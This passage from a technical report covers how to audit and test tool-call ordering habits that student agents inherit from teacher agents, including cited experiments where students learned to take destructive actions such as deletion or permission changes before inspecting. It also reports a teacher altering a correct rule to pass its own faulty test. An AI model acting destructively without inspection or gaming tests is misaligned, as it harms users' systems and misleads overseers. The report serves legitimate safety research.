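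For real trajectories, the auditor can shuffle the calls in each run many times without breaking any dependency, and calculate the statistic for each shuffled set. If almost none of the sets has a rate as high as the teacher's, the dependencies alone probably don't explain the teacher's rate. The shuffled sets show which orders the task allows, but not which ones a sensible agent would choose, because many valid orders put `stat` after the repairs, where it is much less useful.

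A better way to find what is unusual about a teacher is to compare its runs with another teacher's runs on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues compared the targeted observation ratios of four terminal agents this way. The comparison should use the same harness and only tasks that both teachers completed. It won't reveal a habit that the two teachers share.

Oderinwale compared published runs from ten coding agents, and the results show how much the reference can matter. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made its first edit before any search or file read.

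| Agent | Harness | First edit without a search or read |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-agent | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | SWE-agent | 73% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 | SWE-agent | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 | Agentless | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 0% |

Claude 3.5 appears to write fixes too early in SWE-agent but not in Agentless, because Agentless always locates the problem before it writes a fix. Within SWE-agent, GPT-4's timing seems typical compared with Claude 3 Opus but far too early compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

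The high figures may also be misleading. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus created a file and then edited it about twice per run. If the first edit often filled in a new file, such as a script to reproduce the bug, the agent had nothing to inspect beforehand. An auditor would need to know which file each edit changed to separate these cases from careless changes to existing code.

### Transitions and their entropy

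A transition matrix covers every pair of neighbouring calls at once. It has a row for each call, which gives the probability of each possible next call. Its conditional entropy measures in bits how unpredictable the next call is on average:

H(next | current) = −Σₐ p(a) Σ_b p(b | a) log₂ p(b | a)

Here p(a) is how often a is the current call, and p(b | a) is how often b follows it. Zero means each call always leads to the same next call.

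Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, measured how predictable an agent's next call was in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment. Across 322 runs with 6,014 calls, the entropy of the next call was 3.50 bits if they ignored earlier calls, 2.52 bits given the previous call and 1.93 bits given the previous two. The agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time. Jia and Li used such patterns to choose some calls without running the language model. This reduced model queries by about 15–25% on average, usually with similar progress on the tasks.

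Tool calls in ScienceWorld are therefore quite predictable, but predictable calls are not necessarily habitual. An agent that enters a room usually needs to find out what is there, so `look_around` is a natural next step for any competent agent.

The drop from 2.52 to 1.93 bits is also less reliable than it looks. Jia and Li's statistical test implies 20 tools, which can form 8,000 sequences of three calls. With only 6,014 calls, many sequences appear once or never, which makes the next call look more predictable than it is. By the usual approximation, which is rough when data are this sparse, chance alone would lower the entropy by about 0.47 bits, most of the 0.59-bit drop. Chance would account for only about 0.04 bits of the 0.98-bit drop from knowing the previous call, so the effect of that call is well established.

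Jia and Li also analysed 15,980 runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks for agents that use online services. The conditional entropy was 3.62 bits, compared with 10.64 bits for random choice among 1,595 tools. This 66% reduction is weak evidence about order, because much of it could come from tasks that involve a few related tools, whatever their order. An agent converting currencies, for example, would never choose at random among all 1,595. Shuffling the calls within each run would give a better baseline.

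A transition matrix can also miss an order that depends on more than the previous call. Suppose a teacher always runs `stat`, `chown`, `stat`, `chmod` and then the restart. The order never changes, but `stat` leads to `chown` half the time and to `chmod` the other half, so the conditional entropy is 0.5 bits. Conditioning on the previous two calls instead of one reduces it to zero.

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) address this by learning a graph in which the same call can appear as several states, depending on what tends to follow it. This could separate the `stat` before `chown` from the one before `chmod`. They applied the method to an agent that tries to break into test computers. In one scenario, the graph showed that when the agent discovered it could run any command as an administrator, it used this ability immediately only 30% of the time and otherwise kept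 exploring. The graph came from 20 runs, and a language model had grouped the raw commands into categories, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

Transition matrices usually leave out the targets as well. Jia and Li describe a failure in which their system walked to a sink and tried to open it, because agents often open the containers they walk to.

### Four-step sequences

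Counting longer sequences of calls can reveal routines that pairs do not show, such as searching, reading, editing and then testing. Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions in 120 trajectories from three code-repair agents into eight categories, including searching, proposing a fix and running tests, and counted every sequence of four consecutive actions. They also tried sequences of five and six, but four gave the richest set of recurring patterns.

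Successful runs tended to mix exploration, explanation, fixes and tests, while failed runs more often repeated the same kind of action. For example, failed runs by RepairAgent often contained several fixes in a row, and those by OpenHands contained long stretches of searching and exploring.

The sample is too small to measure a habit from the longer patterns, though they can suggest habits to investigate. Eight categories can form 4,096 four-step sequences, but the trajectories contain fewer than 2,500 in total. The sample includes only about ten successful runs from each agent. AutoCodeRover, the third agent, averaged six steps per run, so its successes probably contributed only about 30 four-step sequences.

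Some of the patterns come from the harness. RepairAgent requires a test after each fix, and the version of AutoCodeRover in the study leaves testing out of its workflow. An auditor who compared the two would find a large difference in how often a test follows a fix, but could infer little from it about the underlying models. What looks like several fixes in a row in RepairAgent's log may also include tests between them, if the log records each fix and its required test as one action.

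Small interruptions also affect four-step counts. If the teacher searches, reads, edits and tests, but sometimes checks the current folder along the way, the auditor will count one routine as several different sequences.

### The time of the first change

An auditor can check whether a teacher looks before it acts by measuring when it makes its first change. Ma and colleagues divide the position of the first change by the length of the run, so a first change on turn 6 of 24 gives a value of 0.25.

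This measure also depends on how many turns follow the first change. If a second agent also makes its first change on turn 6 but finishes on turn 12, the measure is 0.5. The second agent appears to have waited twice as long, although both agents took five turns before changing anything. The auditor should therefore report the turn number alongside the fraction.

Neither number measures what the agent did beforehand. It could have spent five turns reading the relevant file or looking in the wrong folder. Shu and colleagues use a more specific measure for tasks with a known solution. They record the first time the agent reads a file that the correct solution changes and the first time it writes to one, so writing to a scratch file doesn't count. They report a run separately if it never reaches one of these points. Dropping such runs would make the teacher look quicker than it was, and recording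 them as zero would make it look quicker still.

### Kendall's tau between two orders

Kendall's tau compares two complete orders of the same calls. It counts the pairs that come in the same order in both lists (C) and the pairs that come in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Suppose the reference order for the billing repair is `stat`, lookup, `chown`, `chmod`, restart. If another run swaps `chown` and `chmod`, nine of the ten pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is 0.8. Moving `stat` from the beginning to just before the restart gives 0.4. τ doesn't measure whether a change is harmless, so swapping `chmod` and the restart also gives 0.8, although the service then starts before the agent has repaired the file.

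Zero is also the wrong reference for tau when dependencies fix some of the order. Two agents that each picked one of the 15 valid orders at random would have an average tau of about 0.48, because they would always agree on the required pairs. An average tau of 0.5 between two teachers is therefore almost exactly what the dependencies would produce. The auditor can avoid this problem by counting only interchangeable pairs, though even these may not be evenly split, as `chmod` and `chown` show.

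Liu and Li calculate tau from the tools that two sequences share and set it to zero when there are fewer than two. This is convenient for scoring a tool recommender, but in an audit it would confuse a lack of evidence with a finding of no relationship. It would be better to exclude such pairs and report how many there were. Liu and Li also remove repeated calls, which can hide a second `stat` after a change.

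They use three other order measures and argue that none is enough on its own. One checks only whether the first tool is right. The first call matters because everything later depends on its result, but two runs can start with the same call and then differ completely.

Shu and colleagues handle repeated calls and targets by aligning two runs. They find the longest series of matching actions that appears in the same order in both, then flag the actions that are missing, added or out of order. Actions match only if their types, targets and effects are compatible. An auditor could use this to find exactly where two teachers' orders diverge, but what counts as out of order depends on which run is the reference.

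### The same pattern in different harnesses

Once an auditor has found a common order, comparing successful and failed runs can help check whether it is useful, but Ma and colleagues show why the result may not apply to another agent. They measured how each pattern related to success within each of 126 combinations of a model and a harness, using the same set of bug-fixing tasks.

| Pattern | Combinations where it went with success | Combinations where it went with failure |
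|---|---|---|
| Exploring before the first change | 26 | 12 |
| Testing after a change | 50 | 33 |
| A lower rate of errors | 47 | 48 |

Some of the disagreement between combinations is probably real, because Ma and colleagues estimate that 69% of the variation between them in the error-rate result, and 75% in the testing result, exceeds what sampling noise would produce. Opposite signs alone do not show that a pattern has opposite effects, since chance would also produce a nearly even split if error rates had no relation to success anywhere. The average effects of all three patterns were close to zero.

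The result for exploring first covers only 40 combinations. In many of the others, too many or too few runs explored first for the researchers to compare them with runs that didn't.

The harness changes how agents behave. Ma and colleagues compared published runs of the same model in different harnesses and found clear differences in every feature of the agents' actions that they measured. It is less clear that the harness explains why a pattern goes with success for one agent and failure for another. The harness explained 64% of the differences in how run length related to success, compared with 10% for the model family. But for testing after a change, only the model family explained the differences better than chance, and for error rates, neither did.

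Shu and colleagues found that the link between order and failure also varied between sets of tasks. In one pattern, an agent repeatedly reads a file, makes a failed or short-lived change and reads it again. This was more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, but more common in successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. It was rare in both, so the reversal could be partly chance. An order's association with failure in another harness or on other tasks is not enough reason to remove it from the training data.

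### Exact search and language-model judges

An auditor who suspects a particular order can search for it directly. Oderinwale's tool, ProcGrep, searches for runs that match an exact description, such as those in which the agent made at least one edit but ran no test before submitting its work. The auditor can also give each run to a language model and ask whether it fits the description.

Oderinwale compared ProcGrep with six language models using the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's matches that are correct with the share of correct runs it finds. ProcGrep scored 1.000. The language models scored between 0.093 and 0.278, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest and DeepSeek's chat model the lowest.

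ProcGrep gets a perfect score by construction, because Oderinwale used its matches as the correct answers. If its parser mislabelled `sed -n` as an edit, the error would appear in both the search results and the answer key, and ProcGrep would still score 1.000. A language model that correctly labelled the command as a read would lose points.

The judges' low scores are more informative. You can tell whether a test came between an edit and a submission by checking a list, so many of the disagreements are probably the judges' errors. But a language model might do much better if it wrote and ran a search program instead of reading each run.

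Exact search is also much faster. ProcGrep took about a millionth of a second per decision, while the language models took 0.66 to 1.73 seconds. A million decisions in sequence would therefore take about a second with ProcGrep and about 8 to 20 days with a language model.

The two methods suit different parts of the audit. A language model can help decide whether an unfamiliar command reads or changes a file, and a person can check a sample of its labels. Once the calls are labeled, there is little reason to use a language model to determine which of two calls came first.

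### A preference with no examples to count

All of these statistics require examples of the behaviour being measured. If a filter has removed every trajectory with a deletion, there are no runs in which to compare `rm` with `stat`, so the precedence rate is zero divided by zero and a transition matrix has no row for `rm`. An auditor could still find the order in which the teacher searches and reads, but that wouldn't show whether a student will later delete files first, as some students did in the experiments on filtered demonstrations.

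The discarded runs may be more useful than the retained ones. In the revised deletion experiment, the filter removed far more runs from the teachers trained to delete than from the control teachers, so a developer who kept a record of what it removed would have a clear warning about the teacher. But if the teacher had no deletion tools, as in the first version of that experiment, the discarded runs might contain only harmless uses of words such as "remove". Someone who receives a filtered dataset may not have the discarded runs, and would then have to test the teacher or the trained student on tasks where deletion is possible.

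## How can a trained agent be tested for a sequencing habit?

A good test gives the trained agent new tasks that can be done in several orders, actually executes its tool calls, and compares its order with the orders other models use on the same tasks. The choice of comparison models matters most. If the agent uses a different order from the model it started as, training changed something, but the agent may not have learned the new order from its teacher.

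An earlier example described a student whose teacher changed file permissions before looking at them. To test whether this student has a disposition, a developer should use tasks that don't involve files, such as fixing who can read a database, a shared calendar or a customer record. In each task, the agent has one tool that reads the current access rules and another that changes them, and it can succeed in either order. The developer then measures how often the agent changes the rules before reading them. This is a first-action rate, but unlike the deletion and `chmod` rates in earlier experiments, it counts inspection calls. An agent that reads the rules only afterwards gets the same score as one that never reads them, so the developer should also report the number of runs in which the agent never reads them.

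### Tasks with room for a difference

A task that allows two orders reveals nothing about an agent's habit if nearly every agent chooses the same one. In the deletion experiment, Dang and colleagues kept the models and tasks the same and varied only the number of non-destructive tools. The table gives the share of tasks on which each model chose a destructive action first.

| Non-destructive tools | Original model | Student | Difference in points |
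|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 82.7% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 68.2% | 27.6 |
| 5 | 9.2% | 49.9% | 40.7 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 35.7 |

When it had only one alternative, the original model already chose destruction so often that the student could hardly exceed it. A developer should therefore try the tasks on the original model and drop those on which it almost always changes the rules first. The developer should then rerun the original model on the remaining tasks and compare the trained model with that second run. Some tasks will have been kept only because the original model happened to read first in the trial, and on those it will tend to change the rules first more often in the rerun. If the trained model were compared with the trial results instead, the same increase could look like an effect of training.

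A few tasks should have only one acceptable order. Dang and colleagues included 20 tasks that forbade destruction, and their students chose destruction on 0–3% of those tasks in nearly every condition, with one exception at 14.1%. The preference was mostly a default that an explicit prohibition could override. For access rules, one task could include an instruction to read the rules first, and another could require the agent to grant itself access before it can read anything. A student that fails such tasks has a more serious problem than a preference between two good orders.

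### Real results and fixed settings

The agent should make its calls in a working environment because a written plan doesn't show how the agent responds to what it finds. Each run should start from the same state, and the reading tool should return accurate results.

Everything except the training should also stay the same, including the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at several effort settings. The agent inspected its changes after its final edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest. A developer who tested the original model at one setting and the student at another could easily mistake the effect of the setting for something the student had learned.

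### What each comparison rules out

The developer needs at least three models to compare with the student, because each rules out a different explanation for the student's order.

| Comparison model | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same model before training | The model already worked in this order |
| A student of a different teacher | Training on any capable agent's runs produces this order |
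| A student trained on the same format without the habit | Short plans, blunt wording or the choice of tasks produces this order |

The trained student has to be compared with the same model before training. When Dang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter student on an eight-billion-parameter teacher's plans, 40.9% of the student's episodes ended in destruction. The student's rate before training was already 25.0%, so the rise was 15.9 points. Comparing the trained student with the original eight-billion-parameter model, whose rate was 6.4%, would have suggested a rise of 34.5 points.

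A second student, trained on a different teacher's runs, should start from the same weights as the first and learn from the same number of runs on the same tasks. Its teacher should be about as capable as the first teacher but should read before changing anything. If both students change rules before reading, the cause is probably something their training had in common.

The same-format student is harder to produce. The developer has to rerun the calls in the new order and record the new results, because moving `stat` earlier in a saved trajectory would leave it with output showing permissions that `chmod` hasn't set yet. If the demonstrations contain no permission change, there is no order to swap, so the control demonstrations have to come from a teacher that writes in the same format but lacks the preference.

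Suppose the student changes the rules first on 40% of tasks, compared with 5% for the original model, 6% for the other teacher's student and 15% for the same-format student. The student's rate is 35 points above the original model's, but only 25 points above it after allowing for the format. The teacher should be tested too. If it reads the rules first on these tasks, the student may have generalized from the file repairs in a way that its teacher does not.

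The same test works for both claims about how students acquire these tendencies. If the demonstrations showed the teacher changing permissions first, a positive result is evidence that the student copied that order and applied it more widely. If the demonstrations contained no permission changes, a positive result is evidence that the student acquired the teacher's preference without seeing it demonstrated.

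### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in the first-action rate from 5% to 15%. The usual approximation for the number of tasks in each group is:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.10. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. The numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.01, so each group needs about 140 independent tasks. With 20 tasks per group, the rate would have to rise from 5% to about 40% for the test to have the same power.

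The formula assumes that the two groups do different tasks. If both models do the same tasks, the developer can compare them task by task, which sometimes requires fewer tasks. About 80 are enough in the best case, where the student changes the rules first on every task where the original model does, plus some others. If the two models' choices are unrelated, comparing them this way doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed.

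As with the precedence rate, new tasks provide more information than repeated runs of the same tasks. At a within-task correlation of 0.3, seven runs of each of 20 tasks provide about as much information as one run of each of 50 independent tasks. More runs of the same 20 tasks could not raise that equivalent above about 67.

### When the training run is the unit

A developer who wants to know whether a particular student is safe to use needs to test it on enough tasks. To show that a training method produces the habit, the developer also needs to test enough students trained with that method, because results can vary from one training run to the next. In the deletion experiment, for example, the three students' rates had a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

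In such cases, the developer should calculate one rate for each training run and compare the rates. If both groups vary as much as the deletion students did, detecting a 20-point difference with 80% power takes about 26 training runs per group. This figure is rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs. Fewer runs would be needed if the control group varied less.

Three runs per group are too few for a permutation test to reach the usual 0.05 significance level. The test measures how often randomly regrouping the runs would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, even if every trained student scores higher than every control. With four runs per group, there are 70 ways, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

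The developer should also choose the main measure in advance. Badertdinov and Golubev repeatedly split an agent's runs into two halves and compared them as if they came from different agents. For the three main measures, the halves differed significantly about 6% of the time, roughly as expected by chance. But the halves differed on at least one of six measures in 30.5% of comparisons, so a developer who checks all six and reports the most striking result will often report a difference that is due to chance.

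They then compared 60 pairs of different models that used the same harness and had nearly equal success rates. Of these pairs, 58 (97%) differed on at least three measures, compared with 0.8% of the comparisons between halves. This is strong evidence that similarly successful agents can work differently. But both halves come from the same trained weights, so the method doesn't measure how much two training runs would differ.

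### The order of the tool list

A preference for whichever tool comes first in the prompt can look like a sequencing habit. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with the same function, description and arguments. GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. The tools' names ended in 1 and 2, which may explain part of the preference.

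Training could strengthen this effect. If the tool that changes access always came first in the list during training, a student could learn to start with the first tool listed, whatever it does. The student would then seem to prefer changing access first in any test that used the same list, but this preference would disappear if the developer reordered the list.

A developer can account for the effect of list position by testing every task with the tools listed in both orders, as Faghih and colleagues did when they studied the effect of tool descriptions. Suppose the student changes the rules before reading them on 60% of tasks when the changing tool is listed first, and on 20% when the reading tool is listed first. The developer should compare the student's average, 40%, with the original model's average over the same two orders. The difference between the student's two rates, 40 percentage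 points, measures the effect of position. A task tested in both orders still counts as one task in the power calculation.

Five tools can be listed in 120 different orders, but five orders are enough to put each tool in each position once. Position probably doesn't explain the `chmod` results, because the menu Dang and colleagues give for that experiment lists `chown` before `chmod`.

### Is the order stable enough to be a trait?

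A disposition has to persist across tasks, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* tests something similar on a large scale. It covers 27,803 runs by 80 models, with 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. A language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. To count as a trait, a feature of the agents' behaviour had to pass three tests:

- **Stability:** When the researchers split a model's runs of one kind of task in half, the averages of the two halves had to agree closely, with a reliability of at least 0.7.
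- **Consistency:** Differences between models on one kind of task had to resemble those on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- **Discriminability:** At least 10% of the variation between runs had to lie between models.

Of 318 features, 79 passed all three tests, including 13 of the 100 that measure how often one kind of step follows another. The strongest of these 13 was planning followed by more planning, which had a reliability of 0.95 and a cross-task correlation of 0.65. Differences between models accounted for 24% of its variation. A model's average can therefore be quite stable even though its individual runs vary a lot.

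This is weaker evidence about the order of tool calls than it seems. All 13 features involve planning, reasoning or reflection, which mostly appear in the text the model writes. None measures how often an agent acts after retrieving information, which would be closer to testing whether it inspects things before changing them. The features also don't adjust for how common each kind of step is. A model that reasons in 90% of its steps will reason after about 90% of its actions, even if its steps are in random order.

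The labels are another weakness. A person also labelled 56 of the steps, and their agreement with the labelling model was low, with a kappa of 0.30. Random mistakes would make a feature look less stable. But if the labelling model responded to an agent's writing style, its mistakes would be as consistent as the style, and a feature could pass all three tests because of those mistakes.

### Three pairs of coding tasks

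In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's behaviour reveals which model is running it. They gave 24 models three small coding tasks, each in two versions that differed in only one way.

| Task | Normal version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a function that handles blank text | No instruction to test the repair | The agent has to run the tests and report the result |
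| Run the tests, then fix a function that identifies even numbers | The tests run normally | The first test command fails with a temporary error |
| Make a function tidy up usernames | The tests agree with the instructions | One test contradicts the instructions |

Running the agent on two versions of a task helps separate a fixed habit from a response to the situation. If only the changed version tells the agent to test its repair, an agent that always tests will do so in both versions, while one that tests only when told to will do so only in the changed version.

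Wang and colleagues converted each run to an ordered list of actions in a common format. They recorded, for example, whether the agent ran a check before or after its last edit and whether it inspected the cause of a failed test before trying again. In one set of runs, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it, and MiniMax M3 also looked at related code and ran the tests.

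The six runs, one for each version of each task, counted as a single sample. The researchers collected 15 reference samples and 15 test samples per model in each of three coding harnesses. Their classifier identified the correct model 91.4% of the time in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

The classifier also used the choice of commands and features of the agent's messages, so its accuracy doesn't show how much it could learn from order alone. When Wang and colleagues broke down its decisions, the organization of the run accounted for about 28% of the evidence.

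Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *AgentTrace*. They asked six models to pass awkward strings, some with invisible characters, to tools that reject badly formatted input, and recorded how the models tried to repair each failed call. A classifier that used the order of the repairs was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 77.0% for one that only counted each type of repair. The order was therefore informative, but the repairs weren't interchangeable. Llama-3-70B often fixed the formatting, while the 8B version tended to shorten the string and fail again, so some of the difference reflects ability.

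### A new harness or a new prompt

A model that can be identified by its behaviour in one harness may not be identifiable in another. Wang and colleagues built separate references for each harness and did not test identification in an unknown one. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with web-browsing agents. Its classifiers identified 14 models well within one harness, but accuracy fell to near chance when a classifier trained in one harness was tested in another. Training on runs from both harnesses gave an average F1 score across models of 0.74 to 0.81. The runs therefore still contained information about the model, but the classifier needed training examples from each harness to use it.

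*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* corrects for differences between harnesses by estimating each harness's average effect and subtracting it. This works if a harness shifts every model by about the same amount, but not if it makes one model inspect earlier and another later. The study also did not vary prompts separately from harnesses, so it can't separate the effect of a harness's usual prompt from that of the harness itself.

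Changing the prompt can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the instructions it contains. When Wang and colleagues told six models to hide or change their stated identity, accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent. Zhao and colleagues found accuracy above 94% under three system prompts, including one with an instruction to deny the model's identity. None of these prompts included instructions about how the agent should order its work.

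Lugoloobi and colleagues used a prompt that prescribed a procedure for browsing a shopping site. With this prompt, the F1 score of a classifier trained on ordinary runs to tell models apart fell from 0.917 to 0.443. It rose to 0.955 after the researchers retrained the classifier on runs with the new prompt, so the models still differed, though not in the ways the classifier had originally learned. Much of the difference may have been in timing, which was the most useful information for at least one of these classifiers and can depend on the computers running the model.

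To test for a sequencing habit, the developer should repeat the whole comparison in a second harness and with a reworded prompt. The developer should then check whether the student still differs from its controls, even if all the models' rates change.

### Recognizing an agent and tracing its habit

Like Oderinwale's classifier, these fingerprinting methods show that agents have consistent habits, but not where the habits came from. None of the studies trained students from known teachers, so they can't separate a teacher's influence from the effects of the original training or later reinforcement learning.

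Similarity to a known model isn't conclusive either. A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list will name the closest model even if the right one isn't listed. Wang and colleagues added an "unknown" option, but the classifier still attributed 12–15% of samples from unlisted models to listed ones. They also cite earlier work in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, so a match could be deliberate.

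A classifier could still help trace a habit if the developer combined it with the controls described above. The developer would train it to tell two teachers apart using only the order of their calls, then apply it to the original model and a student of each teacher. Suppose it attributes 40% of the original model's runs to teacher A, 75% of those by A's student and 20% of those by B's student. Each student has moved towards its own teacher, which general improvement would not easily explain. If both students had moved towards A, the reason might be that competent agents tend to use A's order.

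## What changes the order an agent has learned?

A developer can change the order of an agent's calls through the training data, the teacher, the student's own practice runs, the reward in later training, or rules that the harness enforces as the agent works. Rules have the clearest measured effect on order, but they don't change the agent's weights. The training methods have mostly raised task-completion scores, but their developers did not measure the order of calls.

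### Several valid orders in the data

If a teacher always runs `chown` before `chmod`, a developer can show the student both orders by drawing a graph of which calls depend on which and sampling new orders from it. Suppose the billing repair consists of only four calls: the lookup, `chown`, `chmod` and the restart. They can be arranged in 24 ways, but only three respect the dependencies. At each step, a simple sampler picks at random from the calls whose prerequisites are complete. A uniform sampler makes all three orders equally likely by choosing each call with probability proportional to the number of valid ways to order the remaining calls.

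| Order | Simple sampler | Uniform sampler |
|---|---|---|
| lookup, `chown`, `chmod`, restart | 25% | 33% |
| lookup, `chmod`, `chown`, restart | 25% | 33% |
| `chmod`, lookup, `chown`, restart | 50% | 33% |

Like the random agents described earlier, both samplers put `chmod` before `chown` more than half the time. A developer who wants an even split has to give the first order half of the examples and the other two orders a quarter each.

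*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of reordering on logic problems, where a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. GPT-4o-mini wrote step-by-step solutions and listed the earlier steps that each step used. The researchers built a graph from these lists and added about 600 reordered solutions to each of three datasets of about 1,000 problems. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the three models they trained, though accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.5% in one of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

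Some of this gain may come from the extra training text. He and colleagues checked for that when they shuffled the premises instead of the steps, and shuffling still helped with the number of training steps held equal. Shuffling premises also produced larger gains, averaging 7.8 to 14.4 points. But the model receives premises as input, so their order is more like the order of facts in a user's request than the order of an agent's calls. The scores also don't show whether the models began to vary the order of their own steps.

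The sampling method from He and colleagues can create a new bias. As they describe it, the method places all the steps that are ready, in every possible order, before any steps that depend on them. In the four-call repair, the lookup and `chmod` are ready at the start, so both would always come before `chown`. The method would never produce the first order in the table, and a developer who used it to remove a preference for running `chown` before `chmod` would teach the student to always run `chmod` before `chown`.

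Reordering tool calls takes more work than reordering logical steps, because the developer has to rerun the calls and rewrite any reasoning that describes the old order. Even then, a student model that gives the two orders nearly equal probability can use the same one every time under greedy decoding.

### Orders that shuffling would destroy

Shuffling the four calls without a graph would break a dependency in 21 of the 24 arrangements. The student would be trained on examples in which the service restarts before the repair, or `chown` runs before the call that looks up the name it needs. Li and colleagues' experiment with maths solutions shows how harmful this can be, since shuffling every step wiped out the benefit of training.

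A correct dependency graph doesn't fully solve the problem. Only five of the full billing repair's 15 valid orders put `stat` before both repairs, so if a developer sampled evenly from all 15, two thirds of the examples would teach the student to inspect too late. Adding arrows from `stat` to `chown` and `chmod` fixes this, but someone has to decide which customary orderings are worth protecting before any shuffling starts.

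*SimpleTool* generates a function's name and arguments in parallel, with none depending on the others, so the model has no order to learn within a call. This made calls three to six times faster. Average accuracy was 0.5 to 4.4 points higher than that of the original models, but the new models also had extra training on function calls, which could explain the gain. The method works less well when one argument depends on another, as a line number depends on the file, and its developers suggest generating such arguments together. Whole calls depend on each other much more often. For example, an agent runs `stat` so that the output can affect what it does next.

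None of this helps if keyword filtering has removed the calls in question, since there is then nothing left to reorder.

### A teacher with different habits

A developer can also change how the teacher works before collecting its runs. The instruction to inspect first, which made Claude a better teacher for terminal tasks, was a handwritten example. In AutoMaster, Chen and colleagues give this job to another agent, GPT-6 Astra, which reads runs by the teacher and the untrained student to find habits to discourage and useful behaviour that the teacher rarely shows. It then writes instructions, tries them on a small batch of tasks, revises them and selects 512 runs for training. After seeing how the student performs, it can try again, for up to five rounds. Each round starts from the original student, so the weights from a bad round don't carry over to the next.

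One of the instructions about order tells the teacher to read a failing test and its input before changing any code, and to rerun the check after the last relevant edit. In one task, the teacher had written a faulty test. Without guidance, it reversed a correct sorting rule to satisfy that test and passed 32 of the task's 38 real tests. With the instruction, it found the mistake in its own test, kept the sorting rule and passed all 38.

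Discarding failed runs would remove that example but miss many others. For terminal and web-search tasks, Chen and colleagues compared each selected run with an unguided run of the same task. Both runs succeeded in 79% to 91% of the pairs, so checking only for success would not distinguish them.

AutoMaster also raised scores on web search and software tasks by 1.4 to 4.7 points over training on ordinary successful runs. For the smaller student, the 95% intervals for both gains include zero.

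The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the agent saw scores from the benchmarks used in the final comparison and could choose the best of five students, while ordinary training produced only one. This can't explain all of the gains, since the larger student beat ordinary training in every round on all three kinds of task. But Chen and colleagues give no statistic on the order of the students' calls. The students might have learned to read a failing test before editing, or they might have improved because of one of the many other things the instructions covered.

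### Drift into unfamiliar states

Changing the demonstrations doesn't help much if the student soon drifts into histories they don't cover. Suppose the chance of this is 2% at each step, as in the earlier example, and the student never returns to histories they do cover. On average, it spends about five steps of a 24-step run outside the demonstrations and about 18 steps of a 48-step run, so doubling the length of the run more than triples the number of these steps.

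In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student acts, an expert says what it would have done in each situation the student reached, and the developer adds these answers to the training data and retrains the student. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. For example, if it tends to run `chmod` without looking at the file, the new data would include an expert's next step from that point.

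Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted this to agents that fix software bugs. To check that drift occurs, they first ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and students trained on its runs 50 times each on ten problems. They then converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers that represents its content. The distance between the students' histories and Claude's fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. The distance reflects wording, file contents and the choice of actions together, so it can't show how much of the drift was in the order of calls.

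In this method, the student starts each task and the expert takes over at a random turn, up to turn 30. The expert sees the whole history, rewritten in its usual format, without being told that another model made the earlier calls. It then works to the end of the task, whereas in DAgger the expert supplies only the next step. The developer can therefore discard runs that fail the tests. The training loss covers only the expert's part of the run.

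In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert took over, found it, and wrote and tested a fix.

### Results of expert corrections

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, Lauffer and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student that had already learned from 2,000 of Claude's runs.

| Further training data | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
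| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |

The student trained on the mixture of 1,922 runs fixed 23 more of the 500 bugs than the one trained on 2,000 full expert runs. That is a useful gain, but each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, and another round of training could give a different gap. A smaller student with a weaker expert also gained more from corrected runs than from full expert runs.

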